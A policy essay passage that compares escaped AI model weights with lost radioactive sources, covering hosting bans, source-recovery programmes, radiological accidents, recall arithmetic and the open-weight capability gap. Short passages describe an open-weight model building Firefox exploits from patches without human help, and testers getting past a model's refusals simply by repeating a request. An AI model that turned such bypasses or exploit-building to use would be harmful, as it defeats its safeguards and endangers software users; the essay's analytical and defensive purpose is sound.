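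Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, would be one of the companies affected. It told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs a small number of Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, which keep its data separate. This addresses the worry that data might reach China, but not flaws in the model itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

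A disclosure rule works on companies that care about their reputation and can be fined for lying. It is poorly suited to escaped weights, because a company that knowingly uses a stolen model is already hiding it. It might help with companies that don't know they are using one. To make an honest statement, Airbnb would have to ask its suppliers which models they use, and the suppliers would have to ask theirs. A steelworks does something similar when it demands a radiation certificate for imported scrap.

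A ban on hosting would go further, since it would remove the files from the sites where most people look for them. An American ban would also affect other countries. A Brazilian business that downloads Qwen from Hugging Face would lose that source, and Brazil's government might respond by supporting a domestic host. Enforcing a ban on private possession would require searching people's computers, and no American measure described here goes that far.

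### Going round the checkpoints

People who want a banned file can avoid all the companies that might check it, as those who shared LLaMA by torrent did in 2023. A host in another country can also offer the file, as long as its own government doesn't object. Both methods are well known and easy to learn. A scrap dealer can't avoid a port as easily, because metal has to be moved physically.

Checks in only some places can also move the problem elsewhere. In October 2026, Anthropic called on other American developers and cloud companies to adopt defences against distillation similar to its own, because distillers would otherwise turn to less protected services. It had already restricted suspicious users, banned tens of thousands of accounts, and changed its service so that people could extract 90 to 99 per cent less of its models' reasoning.

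Cheaper hardware will weaken controls on computing. If the memory in an affordable computer doubled every three years, it would grow from 32 gigabytes to 512 in 12 years, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. Better compression would make this possible sooner, by three years for each halving of the bits per parameter.

Much of the burden of screening falls on lawful users. Anthropic says its system for detecting distillation has a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but at that rate a service could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers it checked. The company acknowledges lost revenue and disruption to legitimate users. A host that screened every upload would make similar mistakes, and a small developer might have no easy way to appeal. Security researchers would lose convenient access to the uncensored models that some of them use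 to test defences.

The main reply is that most people use whatever is convenient. Chinese models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter in October 2026, and many of the Chinese models on that service are free to download. Their users still sent requests to a company, presumably because that was easier than finding and setting up the hardware. Even Airbnb, which could afford its own machines, runs its Chinese models through outside providers. If hosts and cloud companies refused an escaped model, many of its potential users would probably choose another one.

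How much this helps depends on the harm. The damage from harassment, spam and simple fraud grows with the number of people involved, so a small inconvenience that puts off nine in ten of those people could prevent most of the damage. For an attack that one capable group could carry out alone, the remaining tenth matters more, and those people are the most likely to look for a torrent. People rarely try to sneak sources past scrapyard detectors. Most of the sources detected there are brought in by people who didn't know what was in the lorry, and someone who did know could shield the source with thick lead.

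## Can copies be recovered, and will holders give them up?

Hosts and cloud companies can refuse an escaped model, but they can't remove copies that people have saved on their own machines. To remove those, authorities would have to find each copy and get its holder to delete it. Governments have decades of experience finding radioactive sources and getting holders to give them up.

### Collecting sources from willing owners

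The Off-Site Source Recovery Program has collected unwanted radioactive sources in the United States since 1997. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, funds and directs it. By December 2017 the programme had collected nearly 40,000 sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017). The programme now reports a total of more than 48,000, from 1,770 sites in every American state and 29 foreign countries. NNSA provides a breakdown as of the end of March 2025.

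| Isotope | Sources | Share of sources | Activity in curies | Share of activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strontium-90 | 314 | 0.6% | 705,559 | 43% |
| Caesium-137 | 5,762 | 12% | 532,779 | 33% |
| Cobalt-60 | 6,897 | 14% | 353,139 | 22% |
| Americium-241 | 28,614 | 59% | 18,585 | 1% |
| All others | 6,861 | 14% | 18,170 | 1% |

Fewer than 1% of the sources contained strontium, but those held over 40% of the radioactivity. A recovery programme with a limited budget can therefore secure much of the radioactivity by recovering the strongest sources first.

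The programme mainly collects disused sources, not lost ones. Owners register them online, and collection is free. According to NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026), the programme and a related project removed 68 devices in 2025 and worked with 60 sites that had volunteered. Each removal took months or years to plan. The related project helps hospitals replace caesium blood irradiators with X-ray machines that do the same job. By early 2026, 94 per cent of the country's caesium blood irradiators had been removed or were under contract to be removed, although the scheme is voluntary.

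Owners will evidently give up dangerous equipment if someone removes it for free and offers a replacement. Finding sources that have no willing owner is a separate task, and Georgia has had to do a lot of it.

### The strontium generators in Georgia

In the early 1980s eight small generators arrived in Georgia to power radio relay stations between two hydroelectric sites in the mountains. Each used the heat from a strontium-90 source to make electricity. After construction stopped at one site, the radio link was no longer needed and nobody looked after the generators. By the end of the 1990s people had taken them apart and left the sources exposed. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014) records that searchers found two sources in 1998 and two more in 1999.

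On 2 December 2001, three men from the village of Lia found two heavy metal cylinders on a forest path while collecting firewood. The snow around the cylinders had melted and the wet ground was steaming. The men decided to spend the night there and used the cylinders as heaters. Two of them lay with their backs about 10 centimetres from the sources for an hour or more, and all three were vomiting before morning.

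One of them went to a village doctor two days later but did not mention the cylinders, and the doctor treated him for poisoning. By 22 December two of the men had burning pain in their backs, and hospital doctors recognised radiation sickness. One man died in May 2004, and another spent more than a year in a French hospital.

Officials set out for the forest the day after the diagnosis, but the road was impassable. They located the sources on 29 December. A recovery attempt in early January failed because of bad weather, so the sources stayed where they were until February.

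The Georgian team had little money and planned carefully. It built a lead container weighing 5.5 tonnes, mounted it on an old army lorry, and trained 41 people to pick up the sources with long-handled tools. At 2 metres the two sources together gave a dose rate of 300 millisieverts an hour. A worker who stood there for 40 seconds would receive

300 × 40 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3.3 millisieverts

The team leader therefore called each worker back after 40 seconds and sent in the next. The workers got both sources into the container within 20 minutes, and the highest dose anyone received was 1.16 millisieverts, below the planned maximum of 10. The 18-kilometre drive from the nearest village had taken three and a half hours.

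The IAEA reported in 2014 that the last two strontium sources were still missing. Officials know this only because they know how many generators came into the country. In June 2002 the agency had begun a wider search of Georgia with sensitive detectors. Some sources had already been found on abandoned Soviet military bases (IAEA, 2002), and UN News' *UN starts search for abandoned radioactive sources in Georgia* reported that over 280 had been recovered since the mid-1990s. In a later search, according to the IAEA, teams with backpack detectors found two caesium sources, one at an abandoned factory and one in a house. No records showed where either had come from.

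### How often stolen sources come back

The IAEA runs a database to which 145 countries voluntarily report radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives the figures the agency released in March 2026. Countries reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, and 730 of these were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55 per cent of the 730 happened during transport. In over 59 per cent of the transport cases, nobody has recovered the material:

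cases in transport ≈ 0.55 × 730 ≈ 400

cases without recovery ≈ 0.59 × 400 ≈ 236

Environment Africa Magazine's *Global atomic energy agency IAEA reveals about 55 of 4626 nuclear* (2026) wrongly reported that the material from over 400 thefts was still missing. The 400 is the number of transport cases, including those in which the material was recovered. Nuclear News and Nuclear Engineering International both put "about 400 incidents" straight after the 59 per cent, where it is easy to misread.

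Even 236 is discouraging, because a stolen lorry is hard to overlook and owners can report these thefts quickly, yet the police usually failed to get the material back. The total includes attempts in which the thief may have taken nothing, so the recovery rate for completed thefts could be lower still. But the database is incomplete. Only 34 countries reported anything in 2025, and some may never have reported a later recovery.

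Few thieves seem to have wanted the radioactive material itself. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), the IAEA could link only about 4 per cent of reported thefts to trafficking. Money was mostly the motive for trafficking where investigators established one, and most attempts were badly planned.

### Istanbul: packages that never left

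*The Radiological Accident in Istanbul* (IAEA, 2000) describes how a company in Ankara packed three used cobalt-60 sources from cancer-treatment machines in December 1993 to return them to their American supplier. The Turkish regulator measured the radiation around the packages and approved their export, but the company kept them.

In February 1998 the company moved two of the packages to Istanbul. When its warehouse there filled up, the company put them in the empty premises next door, which had no lock. The premises changed hands that November, and the new owners sold the packages to two brothers as scrap for about $30. The brothers did not know what the radiation symbols on the packages meant. They and their relatives broke the containers open in a residential street, and ten people developed radiation sickness.

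Local clinics diagnosed food poisoning or lead poisoning. The family seems to have suspected the lead too, because somebody took the lead shielding away and buried it, apparently to protect other people. On 8 January 1999, nearly four weeks after the first symptoms, a hospital doctor heard that two patients had been dismantling lead containers and realised the lead might have been radiation shielding. He alerted a nuclear research centre at 11:30. By 15:00 its staff had measured high radiation at the entrance to a scrapyard.

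It took them two days to get the source out. They first used the yard's mechanical grab to pick up a part they thought contained it, but the part was empty. The next day they worked in pairs, with one person moving scrap aside with a long pole and the other shovelling anything suspicious into a shielded container. They found the source on the fourteenth attempt. They had considered pumping concrete over the whole heap, but then nobody could have identified the source.

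According to the company's records, the other package held a source about seven times as strong. Officials spent weeks searching the scrapyard, the family's homes, a smelter 90 kilometres away and the roads in between, and found nothing. They were searching because the company's records and the American supplier's disagreed about which sources had gone back to the United States. The IAEA concluded that the package had probably been empty all along but could not prove it.

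Turkey then tightened its rules. A company that applies to export a used source must now send it within 15 days and make sure the recipient confirms acceptance.

### Samut Prakarn: a source with nowhere to go

A year later a similar accident killed three people in Thailand. In 1994 a Bangkok hospital had stopped using its cobalt-60 machine, made by the German company Siemens. By then Siemens no longer made such machines, and its local agent had gone bankrupt. The hospital bought a replacement from Nordion, a Canadian manufacturer, but Nordion could not accept the old source because it had not made it. The hospital had no room for both machines.

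The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002) reports that the hospital sold the old machine, with the source inside, to Nordion's Thai agent. Neither told the regulator. The hospital had a lawful alternative because the regulator stored unwanted sources, but private owners had to pay for storage.

The regulator apparently learned in 1996 that the agent had three unlicensed machines, when inspectors visited to check two other sources that the agent wanted to send back to Canada. The regulator had eight inspectors for about 650 licences. In autumn 1999 the agent moved its machines to an unsecured site without permission. A few months later several people got in, took part of one machine and sold it to a junkyard in Samut Prakarn province, near Bangkok. While a worker there was cutting the part up with a torch, the source, which still had an activity of 15.7 TBq, fell out unnoticed.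 Ten people received high doses, and three of them, all junkyard workers, died. Doctors again raised the alarm, and an emergency team had recovered the source by 20 February 2000.

The scrap workers in Istanbul and Samut Prakarn did not know what they had, but the Turkish company, the Thai hospital and the Thai agent did, and their decisions left the sources within reach of scrap collectors. Informing owners about the danger would not have been enough, because somebody also had to make it easier to surrender a source than to store it.

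### The price of getting rid of a source

American owners face the same problem. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) quotes a broker's estimate that disposing of a Category 2 quantity of caesium-137 costs $200,000 to $220,000. The NRC generally does not require owners to dispose of a source they have stopped using if they still use their licence for something else at the site. An official at one medical facility told GAO that without government money the facility would have kept all its caesium machines and accepted the risk.

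An owner who thinks only about money will dispose of a source when

disposal cost − any refund < future cost of storage

Suppose disposal costs $200,000 and secure storage costs $5,000 a year. Storage is then cheaper for 40 years, and the manager who chose it will have retired by the end of that time. If the owner paid for disposal when buying the source, disposal costs nothing more at the end, and storing the source longer only adds expense. A refundable deposit has a similar effect. GAO notes that the refund might not cover the whole cost of disposal, but it would still reward owners for disposing of the source. Having to pay in advance might also lead buyers to choose an X-ray machine instead of a radioactive source.

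Federal rules on setting money aside for disposal cover caesium only above 100,000 curies, and the source at Goiânia had less than 1,400. In 2023 the NRC was working on a rule that would cover more Category 1 and 2 sources, which it planned to finish in December 2027. Illinois already requires owners to set money aside. Texas, Florida and Oregon generally require owners to dispose of a source after two years without use or justify keeping it, and Oregon charges an annual fee for each source.

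In a take-back scheme, the manufacturer agrees to accept the source at the end of its life. This works well for cobalt-60 and iridium-192, because users regularly need fresh sources and can send the old ones back in exchange. But the manufacturer may leave the business before the source has decayed, as the Bangkok hospital's experience shows. If that happened, money held by a third party would still be available.

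Some owners cannot dispose of their sources at any price. American oil-well surveyors use americium-241, which suppliers have imported since 2003. The country's only deep repository accepts only defence waste, and the Department of Energy has ruled that foreign americium does not qualify. NNSA estimates that there are up to 1,000 such sources in Category 3, hundreds of them probably disused. A company that recycles sources told GAO that small surveying firms often ask it for help when they close. It sometimes finds another surveyor to buy the source, but in a few cases the source has stayed with the failing firm.

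### Holders who lose nothing by keeping a copy

People who hold escaped weights do not have these reasons to give them up. A model file takes up a few dollars' worth of disk space, needs no shielding and never makes its holder ill. In Lia, Istanbul and Samut Prakarn, the authorities learned about the sources because the people who handled them went to a doctor. A holder who uses an escaped model for fraud profits from it, and the victim may report the crime without ever learning that a model was involved.

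Disposal is free, since anyone can delete a file, but the holder loses the use of the model. A government could pay people for that loss, but if it offered $1,000 for each surrendered copy, people would make copies to sell to it. They could also take the money and keep a spare, since a person who shows an inspector an empty disk may have another copy in a drawer.

Offering substitutes works better, but only with some holders. Hospitals gave up caesium machines because an X-ray machine did the same job, and the makers of the Vicuna chatbot moved from the leaked LLaMA to its lawful successor once Meta published it. Hobbyists and companies will often do the same if the replacement is good and the licence is clear, though they may well keep the old file. The main worry is people who want a leaked model because it helps with an attack, and they will not accept a replacement that refuses to help.

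Deposits could be useful for organisations that hold weights with the developer's permission. A customer might put down a large sum, which it would lose if a copy carrying its identifying code turned up in public. Nobody would need to prove that the customer had deleted anything. The customer would have a reason to restrict access from the first day and to destroy its copies when the contract ended, since a forgotten copy could cost it the deposit. This would only deter customers that want their money back more than they want to leak the model, and it would not deter a spy working for one of them.

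If a fingerprint showed that a merged model contained leaked weights, some unwitting users would delete it, especially companies with lawyers. But a company that deletes a model may have to rebuild a product, a much larger loss than the few dollars of metal a scrapyard gives up when it hands over a radioactive source.

### Britain's ban on generators of abuse images

If holders will not give up a model willingly, a government can make keeping it a crime. Britain has passed such a law for one narrow class of AI tools. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

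The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but ministers have to bring many of its provisions into force separately. Datalaw's guide for lawyers, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences what is already in force*, says that one batch of offences took effect on 29 June and that many others are not yet in force. The ban on image generators appears to be one of these, so there are no prosecutions from which to judge it.

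The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. It seems not to cover an ordinary image model that a determined user could misuse, but it does cover a version retrained on abuse images. This avoids criminalising millions of lawful users. It also lets offenders start from a model that is legal to download, although they commit an offence as soon as they adapt it.

Police would probably find most of these tools while investigating something else. When they search a suspect's computer for abuse images, they may also find the program that made them. If they find the program but no images, the new offence gives prosecutors a charge they might otherwise lack. The Act also allows customs officers at the border to require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse images, and refusing is an offence. But someone who knows about this power can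 leave the file on a server abroad and download it after arriving.

The ban on supply may matter more than the ban on possession. A website that offers such a tool has to be visible to customers, so the police can find it too. A hobbyist who might have shared a retrained model to show off has a strong reason not to. The law will have less effect on people who already make abuse images in secret, since they already risk prison.

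Lawmakers could agree on this offence because a tool adapted for making abuse images has almost no legitimate use. A leaked general language model is much harder to ban, because the same file may help one person plan a cyberattack and thousands of others write software. A purpose test like Britain's would not cover it, since its developer built it for general use. A government would have to ban the named model outright and decide which researchers and security firms could have it.

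### A ban on importing Chinese AI

In January 2025 US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that came closer to that, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned the import of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. Its penalties came from export-control law, under which a person who deliberately breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Congress has not passed the bill.

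The bill concerned imports, so it would not clearly have covered someone who already had a Chinese model on a disk. It is also unclear what counts as importing a model. Downloading one from a server in China probably would, but downloading the same file from Hugging Face might not if the server were in Virginia. Prosecutors would have had to settle this before charging an ordinary user.

They would also have needed evidence of the download. A host keeps records of who downloaded which file, and people who share a torrent can see one another's internet addresses, so investigators could have identified some users. Others would have hidden their address with a VPN or copied the file from a friend. Investigators could have followed up only a tiny fraction of the millions of downloads.

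Severe penalties do little to make up for this. A simple way to compare two laws is to multiply the sentence by the chance of receiving it:

expected sentence = chance of conviction × length of sentence

If one holder in 10,000 goes to prison, a five-year sentence gives each holder an expected prison time of about four and a half hours, and a 20-year sentence about 17 and a half. People do not decide this way, and the length of the sentence alone would frighten some of them. But a person who feels sure of not being caught has little reason to care whether the maximum is five years or 20.

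Companies and universities would have obeyed. They have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them, so their chance of being caught is far higher than one in 10,000. The bill would therefore have worked best against organisations that use Chinese models openly for ordinary business. The ban also depended on a model's country of origin rather than its danger, so it would have covered a small, harmless model from Alibaba but not an American model with its safeguards removed.

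### The arithmetic of a recall

Suppose that a law, an amnesty and a publicity campaign persuaded 99 per cent of holders to comply. For contaminated objects, this would be an excellent result. If 1,000 table bases each contain the same amount of cobalt, as may have been roughly true of the castings from Juárez, officials who recover 990 of them remove 99 per cent of the hazard, and the remaining ten can't produce more cobalt.

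For copies of a model, what matters is whether any survive. If there are n copies, and each holder independently deletes theirs with probability p, then

chance that no copy survives = pⁿ

With 1,000 copies and p = 0.99, that is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004 per cent

On average ten copies survive, and any one of them is enough to replace the 990 that were deleted. If each holder gave the file to one new person a month, and the new holders did the same, there would be more than 1,000 copies again after seven months. The next table shows how quickly the odds of success fall as copies spread, and how reliable each deletion would have to be for even a 50 per cent chance.

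| Copies | Chance that none survives if 99% of deletions succeed | Success rate needed for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.93% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 99.9993% |

A recall could work if only ten organisations had the weights and all of them cooperated. A developer is in roughly this position if it discovers a leak within hours, while only a customer's employee and a few friends have the file. Meta's takedown notice reached GitHub 17 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared. By then far more people had copies, so a row much further down the table applies.

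The formula assumes that holders decide independently, but most would probably respond to the same news and threats. A frightening prosecution might persuade hundreds at once, which would make complete success more likely than the formula suggests. But some holders would never comply. If 990 people are certain to delete their copies and ten are certain to refuse, the compliance rate is still 99 per cent, but the chance that no copy survives is zero. Ten is a low estimate of the refusals among 1,000 people who went looking for a leaked model.

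Recovery teams looking for radioactive sources can also choose their targets, as with the 314 strontium sources. All copies of a model are equally capable, so nobody can remove most of the danger by collecting the strongest few. The authorities could still prioritize copies by who holds them, since deleting the copy on a popular website does far more good than deleting one on a forgotten laptop.

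### Fewer copies and fewer misusers

The best argument for trying to remove copies, even when some are bound to survive, is that harm comes from people who use the model, and a copy on a disk that nobody else can reach adds no new users. A recall may therefore reduce misuse a great deal even if some copies remain.

The same numbers can illustrate this. Suppose 500 people are looking for the model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of coming across any particular copy. With k copies in circulation, the chance that a given person finds at least one is

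1 − 0.99ᵏ

Suppose 500 people want a leaked model, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of obtaining any given copy. With 1,000 copies in circulation, each person has a 99.996 per cent chance of obtaining at least one, so practically all 500 succeed. With ten copies, the chance falls to 9.6 per cent and about 48 people succeed. Deleting 99 per cent of the copies would therefore keep the model from about 90 per cent of the people who want it.

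This would be a large gain against harms that each user inflicts separately. Fewer people with a tool for making abuse images should mean fewer images, and police could give more attention to each remaining offender. Britain's offence may therefore be worth having even if the tools never disappear.

The calculation is fragile, however, because it assumes that the 500 searchers are strangers working alone, when in practice they would ask one another on a forum. It also assumes that the ten surviving holders and the 48 people who find a copy all keep the file to themselves. If one of them posts it on a public site, the other 452 searchers can download it the same afternoon. Once officials have locked a radioactive source in a lead container, they only have to guard it, but to keep a leaked model scarce, they would have to find and remove each new posting for as long as the model remained dangerous.

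## Does the danger fade, or can it be designed out?

A government that can't recover a dangerous object may be able to wait until it becomes harmless. A radioactive source loses activity at a known rate, so physicists can calculate decades ahead when an orphan source will stop being a serious hazard. An AI model can still do everything it could do before after newer models surpass it, although people sometimes expect models to fade too. Mistral's chief executive called the leaked Miqu an old model, and within five months of the LLaMA leak anyone could download a better model.

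### How long an orphan source stays dangerous

The export declaration for the Juárez machine put its source at 1,003 curies in 1977. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of about 5.3 years, and someone broke the capsule open about 6.1 years after the sale. The decay formula gives

1,003 × (1/2)^(6.1/5.3) ≈ 450 curies

Estimates from the time of the accident are slightly lower. The New York Times reported in May 1984 that the capsule had held about 400 curies in 6,010 pellets. ORAU gives 70 millicuries per pellet, which comes to about 420 curies. The figure on the declaration may already have been out of date, because 1,003 curies of cobalt-60 take seven years to decay to 400. By any of these figures, the source lost more than half its activity in the warehouse.

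It has since lost nearly all the rest. The NRC recorded about 25 roentgens an hour at 5 centimetres from a single pellet. By December 2026, a pellet that the searchers missed would give about 0.09 roentgens an hour at the same distance. Someone who spent an hour that close would receive roughly as much radiation as people get from natural sources in three or four months.

Other isotopes fade much faster or much more slowly. The table shows how many curies would remain of a 400-curie source.

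| Isotope | Half-life | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 43 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iridium-192 | 74 days | 13 | Practically none | Practically none |
| Cobalt-60 | 5.3 years | 351 | 108 | 1.4 |
| Caesium-137 | 30.17 years | 391 | 318 | 149 |
| Americium-241 | 433 years | 399 | 394 | 373 |

Officials need to find a lost iridium source quickly, but after a few years they can stop worrying about it. A caesium capsule lost today, by contrast, could injure the grandchildren of the person who lost it. Despite iridium's short half-life, industrial iridium sources cause more radiation injuries than any others, according to the National Academies, because workers carry them around and sometimes mislay them.

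Even cobalt can stay dangerous for longer than people expect. The National Academies put the irradiator that Delhi University sold for scrap in 2010 at about 3,600 curies. If that was its activity when the university bought it in 1968, about 15 curies remained after 42 years, which was enough to kill a scrap worker. The figure can hardly be the activity at the time of the sale, because the machine would then have held about 870,000 curies in 1968, far more than a research irradiator holds.

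### How soon a stolen model has public equals

Model weights do not decay as radioactive sources do. A copy of LLaMA saved in March 2023 calculates exactly the same answers today, and its owner can move the file to another disk if the first starts to fail. The claim that models become obsolete means that better models overtake them. One way to test it is to measure how long the best closed models stay ahead of those that anyone can download.

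Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched a leading open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

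The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models from March and April. The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

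Government testers have obtained similar results with slightly older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but to one from December 2025 overall. For that model the gap was smaller in cybersecurity than in general ability, the reverse of what the later estimates suggest.

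The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, which might explain the difference. If so, three months is probably too short an estimate for the unfamiliar tasks an attacker might set.

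All these estimates start from the date a closed model became available to the public. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who took an unreleased model could therefore stay ahead of the public for longer than any of these estimates.

Once public models catch up with a stolen model, people who want its abilities no longer need the stolen file. That is little comfort if the abilities are dangerous. A lost iridium source gets weaker every month, but after a year a stolen model's abilities may be available to anyone with a good internet connection. They may not even need special hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

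### Old weights with new tools

A model can also become more capable after it escapes, without anyone changing its weights. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study that rated models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert. When the researchers allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, its rating rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The study found that the best models' ratings had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth

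5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months of progress

That is longer than most estimates of the open-weight gap. Tokens are also getting cheaper. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with it.

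Better defences, by contrast, reduce the danger from a leaked model. In early 2026 Anthropic worked with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to look for flaws in it using Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla later got early access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. If Mozilla fixes every flaw that an old model can find, the model becomes useless for attacking an updated Firefox, but it still works against any program whose makers have not done the same.

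Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before the updated browser reaches users, and during that interval anyone can compare the old code with the new. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the model built the attacks without human help, using web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. An attacker would still have to lure people to the page. Mozilla would have to get its updates to users faster to close the gap.

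Biological vulnerabilities are harder to patch. If a model can help a novice produce a known pathogen, its instructions stay correct even when better models exist elsewhere. The danger falls only if the novice can't buy the materials or if doctors can treat the disease, and both depend on public programmes that take years.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should plan around the time it takes for AI capabilities to spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best model at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, while a fixed capability is expensive at first but soon becomes much cheaper to reproduce.

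Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that each year a bomb needed less uranium, and at a lower level of enrichment. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise have to become more intrusive while working less well. Toner expects a permanent attempt to stop the capability from spreading to be both ineffective and harmful to freedom.

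She would rather use the delay to prepare, and calls it an adaptation buffer. In symbols of time, it is roughly

buffer = date the capability becomes widely available − date people can clearly see it coming

Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access for a while or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. During the buffer, they could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi and colleagues had made a broader case for adaptation in 2024, to which Toner added a deadline.

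In 2026 software companies had a buffer of this kind. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and warned that similar abilities would soon spread. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that schedule, defenders had about 20 weeks between the warning and the release, including the two weeks Z.ai added. This slightly understates the buffer, because GLM-5.3 is still a little behind Mythos Preview, scoring 160 to its 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

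Mozilla used the time well, but the wider results are mixed. After GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had come out as an open-weight model in April. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He now expects companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they maintain software. He also takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but overstretched teams have little capacity left for a worse month.

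Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. AI could advance so fast that governments face several new threats at once, or power companies could find the necessary changes too difficult. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

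A leak can remove the buffer entirely. Toner's plan relies on the best models staying private while others catch up. If a thief publishes the newest model, its abilities become widely available that day. If the developer has not announced the stolen model, the buffer could even be negative, since criminals might start using it before defenders know it exists.

### Machines with nothing to lose

The surest way to prevent harm from lost sources is to avoid using radioactive material. Hospitals irradiate donated blood to disable a type of white blood cell that can kill some recipients, as GAO explains. The usual machine holds caesium-137 inside a shielded chamber, and the caesium emits radiation all the time. An X-ray machine instead produces radiation from electricity and stops when someone switches it off. If the hospital abandons the X-ray machine, a scrap dealer gets ordinary metal and electronics.

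The caesium in these machines is usually caesium chloride, the salt that contaminated Goiânia, and it is especially dangerous to lose. People can inhale or swallow the powder, and it dissolves in water, so rain carries it into soil and porous surfaces. It also stays strongly radioactive for decades, so it has a long time to spread. The cobalt pellets in Juárez were hard to find, but each one stayed in one piece until a foundry melted it.

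According to the National Academies, governments around the world regard caesium chloride as a major threat because it could be used in a dirty bomb, and many are trying to reduce or eliminate its use. These efforts address only a small part of the total stock of radioactive sources. In the United States, 93 per cent of Category 1 sources and 85 per cent of Category 2 sources contain cobalt-60. But the categories rank sources by their danger to someone nearby, so they understate the benefit of removing a powder that could close a city district.

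Replacing a source is also risky, because somebody must remove the old one. The accident that closed a University of Washington building until 2021 happened while a contractor was removing a caesium source of about 2,900 curies. Less than 0.05 per cent of the caesium escaped, but it contaminated thirteen workers and observers, and more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out. None of the thirteen received more than 0.55 millisieverts.

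### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and people who have the weights can often undo the training. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of a hacking task without undoing its training, by repeating the request a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

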